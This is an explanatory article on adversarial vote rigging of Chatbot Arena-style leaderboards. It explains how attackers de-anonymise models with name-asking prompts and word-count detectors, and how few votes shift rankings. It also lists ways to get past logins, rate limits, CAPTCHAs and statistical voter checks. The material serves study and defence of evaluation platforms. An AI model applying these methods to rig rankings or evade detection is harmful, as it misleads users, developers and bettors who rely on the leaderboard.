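# Adversarial manipulation of voting-based AI leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena

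## How hidden votes become a ranking

Voting-based leaderboards rank AI models by asking the public to compare their answers. A visitor reads two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena is the best-known of these sites. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that its anonymity is easy to break. They could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a given model had written an answer. In an offline simulation of the site, roughly a thousand votes cast with that knowledge could move a model up or down the ranking.

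The site began in spring 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under a research collective, LMSYS. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked models on one week of votes and put LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B first. That model now ranks 393rd. In September 2024 the project moved to its own website in the hope of more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), and became known as LMArena. Its founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in April 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In January 2026 they shortened the name to Arena because, the company said, the platform had grown beyond language models.

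The Arena's text leaderboard, the one people usually mean when they call a chatbot "number one", was based on 9,241,799 votes across 427 models on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). The whole platform, where people also compare images, videos and web pages, has collected far more votes. *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post by the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million, along with over 10 million visitors a month. Anyone trying to distort the text ranking has to outweigh only the text votes, and in practice only the small share of them that involves one model and the models ranked near it.

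### One battle, step by step

A battle starts when a visitor types a prompt, which the Arena sends to two models. The sampling policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* typically gives every public model the same chance of selection, with some adjustments, and requires at least one of the two to be public. The other may be an unreleased model that a developer is testing under a codename.

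The two answers appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor can vote at once or send follow-up prompts, which go to the same two models until a vote arrives, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The visitor can choose a winner, call a tie or mark both answers as bad. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, users quoted an early piece of the scoring code that counted both a tie and a "both bad" vote as half a win for each model. Under that rule, either vote pulls the two models' scores towards each other.

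After the vote, the site shows both models' names, adds the result to the leaderboard data, and sends the next prompt to a newly sampled pair. According to the Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if it is cast while the names are hidden. Visitors can also pick two models by name in a side-by-side mode, but the Arena leaves votes cast in that mode out of the public ranking.

Hiding the models' names matters because the Arena has no direct way to check whether a vote is sincere. Preferences have no answer key, so someone who likes the shorter of two answers votes as legitimately as someone who likes the longer. If names were shown, a fan of one model could easily vote for it every time it appeared. With names hidden and, say, 100 models in rotation at equal odds, the favourite appears in only about one battle in fifty, and the fan does not know which one. Voting at random would not help either,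 because random votes push every model towards a 50% win rate, which would lower the win rate of a favourite that was winning more than half its battles.

Anonymity "makes it much harder for adversarial users to game the rankings", as Huang and colleagues put it, but only while voters cannot recognise a model by its writing. After each vote, the voter learns which model wrote each answer, so a person who votes often enough gets a fair sample of each model's writing and some practice at recognising it.

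### From votes to an Arena score

To turn millions of separate verdicts into one list, the Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that Chiang and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founding paper. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, and assumes that the strengths of two competitors fix the odds between them. In the notation of Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, where ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for strength:

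P(A beats B) = e^ξ_A / (e^ξ_A + e^ξ_B)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^ξ_A turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B)), so only the difference between the two strengths matters. Nobody observes the strengths directly, so the Arena estimates them by logistic regression, which finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Because the regression fits all the models' strengths together, a win over a strong opponent raises a model's estimated strength more than a win over a weak one.

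The raw strengths are small decimals. The Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like Elo ratings, the numbers that rank chess players, and describes the step as "purely cosmetic". The result is the Arena score. With strengths expressed in powers of ten, as in chess, the formula for two scores R_A and R_B reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points makes the exponent −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so the leader should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of its battles. With a lead of 10 points, it should win 51.4%. In a thousand battles, that is about 514 wins and 486 losses, a difference no single visitor would notice.

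The scores were Elo ratings at first. LMSYS announced the switch to the Bradley-Terry model in a December 2023 post also titled *Chatbot Arena*, when the site had about 130,000 votes. Elo suits players who improve or decline, because it updates after every game and gives recent games more weight. A fixed version of an AI model does not change in this way. The Bradley-Terry model counts old and new votes equally, apart from a reweighting step that LMArena applies to treat models with few battles fairly. A burst of dishonest votes just before a deadline therefore gets no extra weight for being recent, and a long record of honest votes dilutes it. But the dishonest votes don't lose weight with age either, so they keep affecting the scores unless the Arena finds and deletes them.

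### What 500 dishonest wins are worth

If a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 battles against equally strong opponents, and an attacker adds 500 battles and votes for the model in every one, its record becomes 5,500 wins in 10,500 battles, a win rate of 52.4%. Against equal opponents, the score depends on the ratio of wins to losses. That ratio has risen from 1 to 1.1, which adds 400 × log₁₀(1.1), or about 17 points. This calculation assumes that the opponents' scores stay fixed, but in practice they would fall slightly, widening the gap. Honest voters would have given the model about 250 of the 500 added battles anyway, so the attacker changed only about 250 results.

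How far 500 votes go depends heavily on how many honest ones are already there:

| Honest battles on record, half of them won | Win rate after 500 dishonest wins | Gain in Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.7% | about 120 points |
| 10,000 | 52.4% | about 17 points |
| 43,000 | 50.6% | about 4 points |

The top row represents a newly listed model, because the Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes, although it typically waits for more. The bottom row is roughly the average number of votes per model on the text leaderboard of November 2026, which had 427 models and 9.24 million votes, each comparing two models. Vote counts vary widely between models. In the older voting records that Huang and colleagues used for their simulation, the five top-ranked models had between 14,514 and 77,509 votes each.

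A gain of 17 points can move a model up several places because scores near the top of the leaderboard are close together. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, followed by models at 1,520, 1,512, 1,512 and 1,507. The models from sixth to fifteenth place were within 11 points of each other. A gain of 17 would have taken the model in fourth place past the leader and the model in tenth place up to third. Even the four-point gain in the bottom row would have lifted the tenth-place model to about sixth. The leader's seven-point margin corresponds to winning 51% of battles against the runner-up.

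The Arena publishes how uncertain these places are. Since November 2025 it has given each model a unique rank, based on its score, and a "rank spread", the range of places compatible with the margins of error. The Arena defines the best place in the spread as one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest plausible score. The worst place reverses the comparison. Readers who check the spread will see that many neighbouring models are in effect tied and will give little weight to a move of four points. But most people who quote a ranking quote the single number, which a few votes can change while the spread stays almost the same.

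### Who gains from a false ranking

Model developers have the most obvious motive for manipulation. According to Fleisig and colleagues, a high rank can affect which models users choose, how much publicity a company gets, funding decisions and, eventually, revenue. Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)* recounts that in April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that differed from the one it released to the public. This involved no false votes, but it suggests that Meta valued a good score. The Arena's current policy requires developers who want a score published before a model's release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

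A developer can gain by raising its own model's rank or lowering a competitor's, but raising its own is much easier. Huang and colleagues point out that a model's owner can log every answer its servers produce and check the anonymous answers in battles against that log. A rival has no such log and has to recognise the model by its style.

People with no stake in AI can bet on the ranking. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, use the leaderboard to settle bets on which company has the best model. On Kalshi, a US exchange, a *TOPMODEL* contract pays $1 if a named model is top of the leaderboard at 10:00 a.m. Eastern Time on a set date. The rank allows for margins of error, so models can tie, and the higher Arena score breaks the tie. Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract pays if a company holds sole first place at any daily check before the deadline. In November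 2024 Kalshi (2024) also filed terms with the US regulator for a market on the gap, in Elo points, between the best OpenAI model and the best Google model. A bettor in that market could profit from a change in the scores that did not change the models' order.

These terms suit a manipulator. A bettor needs the ranking to be wrong only for one moment, whereas a developer who wants a lasting high place needs the false votes to survive any later checks by the Arena. Revisions to the leaderboard after expiry don't affect *TOPMODEL*, so the bet would still pay if the Arena deleted the votes a week later. Kalshi can review an outcome before it settles the contract, but it normally settles within a day. The bettor can also choose the target, backing whichever model near the top has the fewest votes and the longest odds.

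Bets on unlikely winners pay the most. On 3 January 2025, according to a post by Akim Mousterou (2025), traders on the rival market Polymarket gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of leading the Arena at the end of the month and ChatGPT 13%. At 13 cents a contract, $1,000 would buy about 7,700 contracts on ChatGPT, which would pay about $7,700 if it came first. Kalshi's rules for *TOPMODEL* set a "position accountability level", the size at which an exchange begins to scrutinize a trader's holdings, at $25,000 per model for each member.

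The sums have since grown. Accrue, a site that lists such markets, showed $29.0 million traded on which company would have the best model at the end of January 2026, as decided by the leaderboard. That figure overstates the prize, because it counts a contract again each time it is resold, and $7.5 million of it was on Meituan, a Chinese company whose contracts ended at zero. How much a single manipulator could win depends on how many contracts other traders will sell before the price moves, which is far less than the total traded. Similar bets are still available. The rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* name the same leaderboard as their source and use alphabetical order as the last tiebreaker if two companies' models have the same exact score.

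## Identifying the hidden models and voting for one of them

In every battle, an attacker must work out which models wrote the answers and then decide how to vote. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min et al., 2025) defines each step as a function. The de-anonymizing function takes a prompt and an answer and returns a guess at the model that wrote the answer. The voting function takes the guesses for both answers and returns one of four actions: a vote for the first answer, a vote for the second, a tie, or no vote. The target model is the one whose rank the attacker wants to change. The simplest policy is to vote for it whenever it seems to be present and to abstain otherwise. Huang and colleagues used this policy for their main results. To lower a model's rank, the attacker votes against it instead.

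The attacker has no inside access and uses the site like any other visitor. Identifying the model behind an answer is much easier than naming the author of an unsigned text, because the attacker can choose any prompt and the public list of models that might answer is short. For a small fee, attackers can also collect as many samples as they want on the same topic from each model through its developer's paid service.

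### Asking a model its name

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it what it is. Huang and colleagues tried five questions of this kind, with 1,000 queries for each. Their main text reports that "Who are you?" was over 90% accurate for every model they evaluated, but their appendix gives lower figures for eight of the 21 models listed. One version of GPT-4o identified itself 16.4% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash never did.

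Other questions fill most of these gaps. The same GPT-4o version was identifiable 99.9% of the time when asked "What is your model name?" With the best of the five questions for each model, the rate exceeds 90% for 19 of the 21 models. The exceptions are GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 67.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 0% on every question. But these figures matter little in practice, because the Arena was already filtering out conversations of this kind, so a serious attacker has to recognise a model from an answer that does not mention its name.

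### Recognising a model by its words

Huang and colleagues trained detectors, classifiers that decide whether an answer came from the target model. They used 22 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and 200 prompts in each of several categories. Every model answered every prompt 50 times, for a total of 220,000 answers per category. They trained a separate detector for each prompt, so a detector only had to compare answers to the same prompt.

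The detectors are simple. They use logistic regression, the technique the Arena itself uses to compute its scores. With word counts as the input, the detector multiplies the number of times each word appears (x₁, x₂ and so on) by a weight learned from the samples (w₁, w₂ and so on), adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(target wrote the answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

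Words that the target model uses more often than other models get positive weights, and words it uses less often get negative weights. The detector does not account for word order or meaning.

Detectors that measured only the length of an answer were right about 63 to 78% of the time, depending on the target model. Detectors that counted how often each word appeared were right 92 to 96% of the time on English prompts.

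*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why such a simple method works. Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a neural network to tell apart answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Randomly shuffling the words of each answer hardly lowered accuracy, so most of the signal lies in which words a model picks, and counting how often each word appears preserves that information. In a related experiment on four smaller models, asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

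### How far this carries over to newer models

The 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is near the top of the ranking now. Later studies used newer models, but their tests were also harder because the prompts were not in the detector's training data. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) gave detectors two answers, one from the target model and one from another model, and had them pick the target's, so guessing would score 50%. On prompts from the Arena, a detector using word counts correctly picked GPT-4o 71% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 85% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%. A stronger detector built on a language model scored 91 to 100%.

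These results are compatible with the 92 to 96% that Huang and colleagues found, because an attacker who chooses the prompt can collect samples for it in advance and doesn't need a detector that works on unfamiliar prompts.

Telling closely related models apart is a more serious difficulty. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues used logistic regression to identify models on about 800 open-ended prompts, testing it only on prompts absent from its training data. It picked the right model out of eight from different families, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, about 80% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Between two models of the Llama family, it was right only 61 to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy also fell sharply on tasks that leave little freedom in how to answer. Sun and colleagues had the same trouble with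 related models. Their network sorted answers from four sizes of the Qwen model correctly 59.8% of the time.

The leaderboard ranks every version separately, so an attacker who can recognise only a model's family will often vote for the wrong version. New releases make recognition harder still. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions from each of five model families, then tested them on the other three. The best existing method fell from 99.6% to 72.0%, and their own, designed to withstand such changes, fell from 99.7% to 84.3%. A detector may thus perform poorly within months of being trained. Attackers can retrain it fairly easily, because anyone can query a new model as soon as it goes on sale, but outsiders have no samples to train on for unreleased models listed under codenames.

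Current chatbots can partly identify hidden models without being trained for the task. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which AI had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It named the exact model for only 10.7% of all the texts, and for just one of the 1,792 that came from models released in 2026. This method would be useless for promoting one model over others from the same company, but it might be enough for a bettor who cares only which company comes first.

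Companies' models therefore still have distinct styles, so hiding a model's name does not hide which company made it. It is less certain how reliably an outsider could identify an exact version among today's leading models, because none of these studies repeats the original test, with a separate detector for each prompt, on those models.

### Voting in a simulated Arena

To measure how much recognizing a model helps an attacker, Huang and colleagues simulated the second step, voting, on a platform that the Arena team supplied. The simulation started from 1,670,250 real votes, 576,375 of them ties, covering 129 models. The simulated attacker entered one battle after another and voted whenever the detector found the target. The simulation recomputed the ranking after every 1,000 interactions, counting each prompt the attacker submitted as an interaction whether or not a vote followed. The attack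 ended when the target reached the desired place.

| Target model | Move | Adversarial votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Dolly v2 12B | 128th to 125th | 508 | 30,000 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 125th to 129th | 574 | 40,000 |

An adversarial vote is cast to change the target model's ranking, regardless of the quality of the answers. The 477,322 people who cast the real votes averaged 3.5 each, so the 3,127 adversarial votes that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in first place equal the number cast by about 900 ordinary visitors.

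At the bottom of the list, Llama 13B had only 2,443 honest votes and needed fewer interactions to climb four places than Dolly v2 12B, with 3,484 honest votes, needed to climb three. Near the top, the number of interactions needed depends on which model is ranked just above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached fourth place after 18,000 interactions, but third place took 144,000. That one step accounted for more than half of the interactions needed to reach first.

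Huang and colleagues write that moving a model one place up or down takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two one-place moves in their table of top models took 1,236 and 3,125 votes. The second took almost exactly as many votes as the climb from fifth to first. The "roughly a thousand votes" in their abstract is a fair guide to many small moves, but not to reaching first place.

### Why so few battles are useful

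The attacker in the top row of the table submitted 66 prompts for every vote. That follows from how the site pairs models. If it draws two different models at random from 129, the chance that neither is the target is 128/129 × 127/128, or 127/129. The target therefore appears in 2/129 of battles, about 1.6%. With a detector that recognises it 95% of the time, the expected number of interactions for 3,127 votes is:

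3,127 / (2/129 × 0.95) ≈ 212,000

This is within 3% of the simulated figure. The attacker can't control how often the Arena shows the target, though it may show a new model more often. If the target appeared in one battle in ten, the same 3,127 votes would take about 33,000 interactions.

Because the target appears so rarely, most detections can also be wrong even at 95% accuracy, as the following calculation, which is not from the paper, shows. Suppose a detector recognises the target in 95% of the battles where it appears and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. In 10,000 battles the target appears 155 times. The detector recognises it in 147 of these and raises 492 false alarms in the other 9,845. Only 147 of its 639 detections, or 23%, are correct. If the 5% applies to each answer separately, every battle offers two chances to wrongly attribute an answer to the target, and the share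 of correct detections falls to about 13%.

The reported vote counts seem to leave out these mistakes, since the votes in the simulation amount to 1.5% of the interactions, almost exactly the rate at which the target appears. False alarms in 5% of the battles without the target would have added about 10,000 votes to the 3,127 used to move the target from fifth place to first.

The same gap affects the paper's test of weaker detectors. Lifting Llama 13B by 50 places took 1,246 votes and 80,000 interactions with a perfect detector, and 1,383 votes and 100,000 interactions with one that was 90% accurate. Huang and colleagues conclude that an imperfect detector can still serve the attacker. But with the 90% detector, votes came to 1.38% of interactions, close to the 1.40% expected from a detector that missed a tenth of the target's appearances and never raised a false alarm. The test shows that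 missed targets add little to the attacker's work, but it does not seem to measure the effect of false alarms.

Another of their experiments varied what the attacker does when the detector does not find the target: abstain, vote for a random answer, call a tie, or mark both answers as bad. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 206,000 interactions when the attacker abstained and between 192,000 and 196,000 with the other options. For other moves, the order of the options changed, and the researchers saw no clear pattern. The results suggest that random votes on other models do little harm to the target, so false alarms need not defeat the attack. But false alarms multiply the number of votes the attacker has to cast, by more than four in the example above, which also leaves more evidence.

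In practice, though, false alarms would fall mostly on models that write like the target, especially other versions of the same model, rather than at random. If half of the 10,000 stray votes went to just two of those versions, each would receive about 2,500, not far short of the target's own total. An attacker trying to raise one version's ranking could end up raising the others almost as fast.

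The attacker could reduce the problem by requiring a higher probability before voting, but would then miss more of the target's answers. How well this works depends on how cleanly the detector separates the target from other models, which cannot be determined from a single accuracy figure. For nine in ten detections to be right while the detector still catches 95% of the target's appearances, it could raise false alarms in no more than about one battle in 600.

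### Why a model's owner has an easier task

Model developers can avoid most of this guesswork by checking answers against their own logs. Two models are very unlikely to produce the same long answer word for word, so a match is almost never a false positive, even when the developer's other models closely resemble the target.

A developer can also test an answer against the model itself. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, assume an attacker who can see the target's logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into a probability for each possible next word. From these the developer can compute how likely the model was to produce the whole answer:

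log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(word t | prompt, words before t)

The sum runs over every word in the answer. A model tends to write words to which it assigned high probability, so its own answer usually scores higher than a rival's answer to the same prompt. Outsiders generally cannot run this test on a closed model, but anyone can download an open-weight model and compute the probabilities, so the owner of an open-weight model has a smaller advantage over outsiders.

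Huang and colleagues add several methods that require control over the model. A developer can search the training data for passages the model predicts unusually well, which make its answers easy to recognise. The developer can also train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret prompt, or plant a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in word choice that only someone who knows the scheme can detect. An outsider might also exploit a watermark, but would need to know how it works, and companies rarely publish that.

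None of these methods makes the model appear more often, so even a developer who could recognize it every time would have the same long wait between battles that include it.

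## Defences that raise the price or expose the voter

Because the target model appears so rarely, an attacker has to submit dozens of prompts for every useful vote, and a platform can make each of those prompts more expensive. Huang and colleagues judge most defences by how much they add to the attacker's bill:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

The attack needs N actions, each of which is either an interaction or a vote. The platform lets each account take at most m actions, so the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up, at c_account each. Each action costs c_action, and building the detector has a one-time cost of c_detector.

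### The bill without any defences

Nearly all of the detector's cost goes on sample answers. Huang and colleagues collected 50 answers per model to each prompt and set the length at 512 tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill for text. That makes 25,600 tokens per model. At $5.00 per million tokens, the highest price among the closed models they tested, one model's answers cost $0.128. At $1.80 per million, an open-weight model's answers cost $0.046. They assumed 10 closed models and 20 open ones:

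10 × $0.128 + 20 × $0.046 = $2.20 per prompt

Two hundred prompts therefore cost at most $440. If there are no other defences, the attacker needs only one account and each action is almost free, so the first two terms of the formula are close to zero and the $440 is nearly the total cost.

An attacker could probably pay even less. Each detector works for one prompt, so an attacker who can reuse a prompt indefinitely needs only one good prompt, at $2.20. That price also buys more answers than the training used. Each detector was trained on 50 answers from the target model and 50 drawn from all the other models together, and 100 answers cost at most 26 cents. However, a detector trained on so few answers may not have a low false-alarm rate.

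### Logins and rate limits

Requiring visitors to log in with an email address, phone number or social media profile raises c_account, the cost of obtaining each account. Most honest visitors already have one of these and pay nothing extra, while an attacker who wants hundreds of accounts has to obtain hundreds of credentials.

However, credentials are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what vendors charge to verify a fake account by text message. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time.

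A login requirement does little without a rate limit on each account, because the attacker can buy one account and use it for the whole attack. A rate limit also does little if new accounts are free. The two defences work as a pair because the formula for the attacker's cost multiplies the number of accounts by their price.

Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' habits, for example their median number of queries. A limit at the median would, by definition, keep almost half of honest users below their normal usage. A looser limit would restrict fewer of them, but an attacker would then need fewer accounts.

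The formula also leaves out time. If each account is limited to 20 interactions a day, an attacker would need 10,300 accounts to complete in one day the 206,000 interactions that moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first. Over 30 days, the attacker would need only 344 accounts, which would cost about $90 at 26 cents each. A daily limit therefore hinders a bettor with a deadline much more than a developer who can wait.

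Logins can also drive away honest visitors or change how they behave. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently if they are no longer anonymous, which would alter the mix of prompts and votes behind the ranking. Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw studied 136 wikis that started requiring accounts. According to the Community Data Science Collective's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, the rule deterred poor contributions but reduced good ones by much more, and even people who already had accounts contributed less. Voting on chatbots takes far less commitment than editing a wiki, so the effect may differ in size.

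### CAPTCHAs and fresh prompts

Two other proposals raise c_action. One is to require a CAPTCHA, a small test meant to tell people from programs, for every prompt or vote. hCaptcha's *How much is Google's bot detection really worth?* reports that solving services charge under $1 per 1,000 tests for reCAPTCHA, Google's version. hCaptcha sells a rival product and has reason to make Google's look weak, so the figure is good only as an order of magnitude. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers can also use off-the-shelf AI models to solve many visual CAPTCHAs automatically and cheaply.

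CAPTCHAs slow down honest users and annoy some of them. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2025), in *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study*, timed more than 3,600 people, mostly students, on a university's account pages over 13 months. Ticking the checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average. About a fifth of the people also had to pick out images, which brought their average time to 10.3 seconds, and about 40% of those surveyed about the image test found it annoying. The researchers concluded that this type of reCAPTCHA offers "practically no security". At the overall average of 3.5 seconds, solving 206,000 of them by hand would take about 200 hours. A solving service would charge about $200 at the hCaptcha rate.

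The other proposal is to reject prompts that someone has used before, or give votes on them less weight. The attacker then has to find a new prompt and train a new detector each time, at $2.20 per action.

The table lists the price of each defence separately for the fifth-to-first attack. The account price is the Cambridge average for the United States, and the CAPTCHA price comes from hCaptcha. Both are illustrative, and the limit of 20 actions per account is arbitrary.

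| Defence | Price | Cost if all 206,000 interactions count | Cost if only the 3,127 votes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, with 20 actions per account | $0.26 per account | $2,678 | $41 |
| CAPTCHA | $0.001 per test | $206 | $3 |
| Fresh prompts | $2.20 per prompt | $453,200 | $6,879 |

Fresh prompts are by far the attacker's largest expense, but their total cost depends on when the platform counts a prompt as used. If a prompt is used up only when someone votes on it, the attacker can submit the same one repeatedly, abstain until the target appears, vote once and move on to the next, which takes 3,127 prompts in total. To force the higher price, the platform has to count a prompt as used as soon as anyone submits it. Even then, an attacker who used the 26-cent detector would pay about $53,000 rather than $453,000.

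A developer who can match answers against its own logs would not need to train a detector, and neither would anyone who can read the target's watermark. Other attackers would not have to train a new detector each time if they had one that worked on unfamiliar prompts. Cho and Kim's results with their best detector suggest that this is feasible, although their test assumed that the target was one of the two models, which an attacker in a real battle cannot assume.

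Honest users also repeat prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high rates of identical or nearly identical prompts in Arena data within a single month and substantial rates between months. One real prompt in Huang and colleagues' sample is just "Buenas noches!" A strict rule against repeated prompts would discard votes on greetings and common questions, while an attacker could get around a loose one by changing a few words.

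Whether these costs deter an attack depends on what the attacker stands to gain. In this example, login, CAPTCHAs and a $440 detector would together cost the attacker about $3,300. The $1,000 bet on ChatGPT at January 2025 prices would have earned a profit of about $6,700, enough to cover that cost but not the lower of the two costs for fresh prompts. Someone with a larger bet, or a company with a product to sell, could afford more.

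### Comparing a voter with honest voters

Platforms can also use the voting record to identify dishonest voters and ban their accounts. The same cost formula applies, because an account that the platform catches after 30 votes gives its owner only 30 votes. Huang and colleagues therefore measure their two statistical tests by how many votes a dishonest user can cast before being detected.

The first test needs only a model of honest behaviour, which the platform can estimate from past votes. It starts with the likelihood of a user's votes x₁ to xₙ, meaning the probability that an honest user would have cast exactly those votes. Assuming that the votes are independent, this is a product:

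L(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ)

The test statistic is T(x) = −2 ln L(x), which grows as the votes become less probable. To find out how large is suspicious, the platform simulates k honest voters, s₁ to s_k, and computes the share whose statistic is at least as high:

p = (number of simulated voters with T(s) ≥ T(x)) / k

If p is below 0.01, the platform treats the user as dishonest. Suppose someone votes in three battles where 80% of honest voters prefer the first answer, and picks the second every time. The likelihood is 0.2³, or 0.008, and T is 9.7. Every other set of three votes is more likely, so only 0.8% of simulated honest voters score as high, and the test flags the user after three votes. Most battles are much closer, so votes in them reveal much less about whether a user is honest.

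Huang and colleagues used public Arena data to try the test on two kinds of attacker. Both always voted for the target model when it was present. In all other battles, one voted at random, and the test could detect it because random votes often go against models that honest users clearly prefer. The other followed the public ranking and easily avoided detection.

The test, as defined in the paper, also has a blind spot that the paper does not discuss. It flags only improbable votes, and a vote for a strong model is not improbable. Suppose honest voters prefer the target in 60% of its battles. An attacker who votes for it every time produces the most probable record possible, so every simulated voter has a T at least as high and p equals 1, however many votes the attacker casts. If honest voters prefer the target in only 40% of its battles, p falls below the threshold at the attacker's sixth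 vote, since 0.4⁶ is about 0.004. The test thus gives some protection against people promoting weak models and almost none against people promoting strong ones. Counting how often a user votes for each model would help, because an honest voter would choose the 60% favourite ten times out of ten with a probability of only 0.6%.

However, counting votes for the target exposes an account only if it casts enough of them. Spread over 10,300 accounts, the 3,127 adversarial votes average fewer than one for every three accounts. A tight rate limit makes the attacker buy more accounts, but it also leaves less evidence of manipulation in each.

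With a threshold of 0.01, the test also wrongly flags up to 1% of honest users, or nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 people in the voting data. An attacker casting 3,127 votes at 20 per account would need 157 accounts. Even if the test caught all of them, they would make up only about 3% of the flagged accounts at that rate. The honest users it flags would tend to be people with unusual tastes, so deleting their votes would bias the ranking towards the majority's preferences.

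### Publishing a slightly false ranking

The second test is meant to detect attackers who copy the public ranking. The platform keeps the true scores private and publishes scores with random noise added. Honest visitors judge the answers in front of them, so their votes follow the true scores on average, while an attacker's votes will repeat the errors in the published ranking.

Now the platform can predict how both groups vote, and it compares the two predictions with a likelihood ratio:

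Λ(x) = P(x if the voter is an attacker) / P(x if the voter is honest)

A high ratio points to an attacker. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test catches more attackers for the same rate of false accusations, as long as both predictions are right. The predictions come from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the true scores for honest voters and the published ones for attackers. To get the probability that a vote goes to model i, Huang and colleagues then multiply together its chances of beating each of the other models:

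P(i) = P(i beats 1) × P(i beats 2) × …, leaving out i itself

These numbers are not probabilities, because they do not add up to 1. With three equally strong models, each gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Dividing each number by the total makes them add up to 1, but the product still describes a model beating all the others at once, whereas a voter sees only two. For example, if one model beats each of two equal rivals 75% of the time, the normalised formula gives it 69% of the votes. If the site draws pairs at random, the model appears in two-thirds of battles and wins three-quarters of those, so it actually gets 50%. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the pair in each battle is safer.

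In experiments, Huang and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve) to the scores. More noise made it easier to catch attackers who relied on the published ranking. It also moved models further from their true places, and large amounts of noise changed the order significantly.

A rough calculation, again not from the paper, shows how steep this trade-off is. Suppose model A truly leads model B by 50 points, but the published scores put B ahead by 50. Honest voters choose A 57% of the time and the copying attacker 43%. Each vote for B multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.33, and each vote for A divides it by 1.33. The attacker would typically have to vote on this pair about 112 times for the ratio to reach 100 to 1. If the true and published leads were only 10 points, it would take about 2,800 votes, yet even an error of that size would change the order at the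 crowded top of the November 2026 leaderboard. Larger gaps elsewhere on the list would provide more evidence per vote, but an account limited to a few dozen votes would still be hard to catch without badly distorting the published ranking.

The attacker can also stop copying the ranking and judge the answers sincerely whenever the target is absent. The voting record would then look ordinary, and a language model could do the judging cheaply. If the platform gave each visitor a differently falsified ranking, an attacker with many accounts could average the versions to approximate the true one. Honest readers would also see a leaderboard that the platform knew was wrong.

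Huang and colleagues call it "almost unfeasible" to keep out an attacker with enough money to hire many real people to vote. These people would have their own accounts, pass the CAPTCHAs and vote honestly in every battle that didn't include the target model. At one minute per battle, 206,000 interactions would take about 3,400 hours and cost about $17,000 at an illustrative wage of $5 an hour.

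## What the Arena has adopted and what remains exposed

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to the Arena in August 2024, five months before they published it, and then worked with its team on defences. They list Cloudflare's bot protection, detection of malicious users and rate limits as already in place, and describe Google's reCAPTCHA and a login as "being integrated".

Zhao, Rush and Goyal, writing at about the same time, list reCAPTCHA v3 as already in use. They also mention a daily limit on votes from each IP address and a filter for the most repeated 0.1% of prompts. Both accounts may be right, since reCAPTCHA v3 scores visitors in the background without showing them a test and Huang and colleagues may have meant a visible one, but neither paper settles this.

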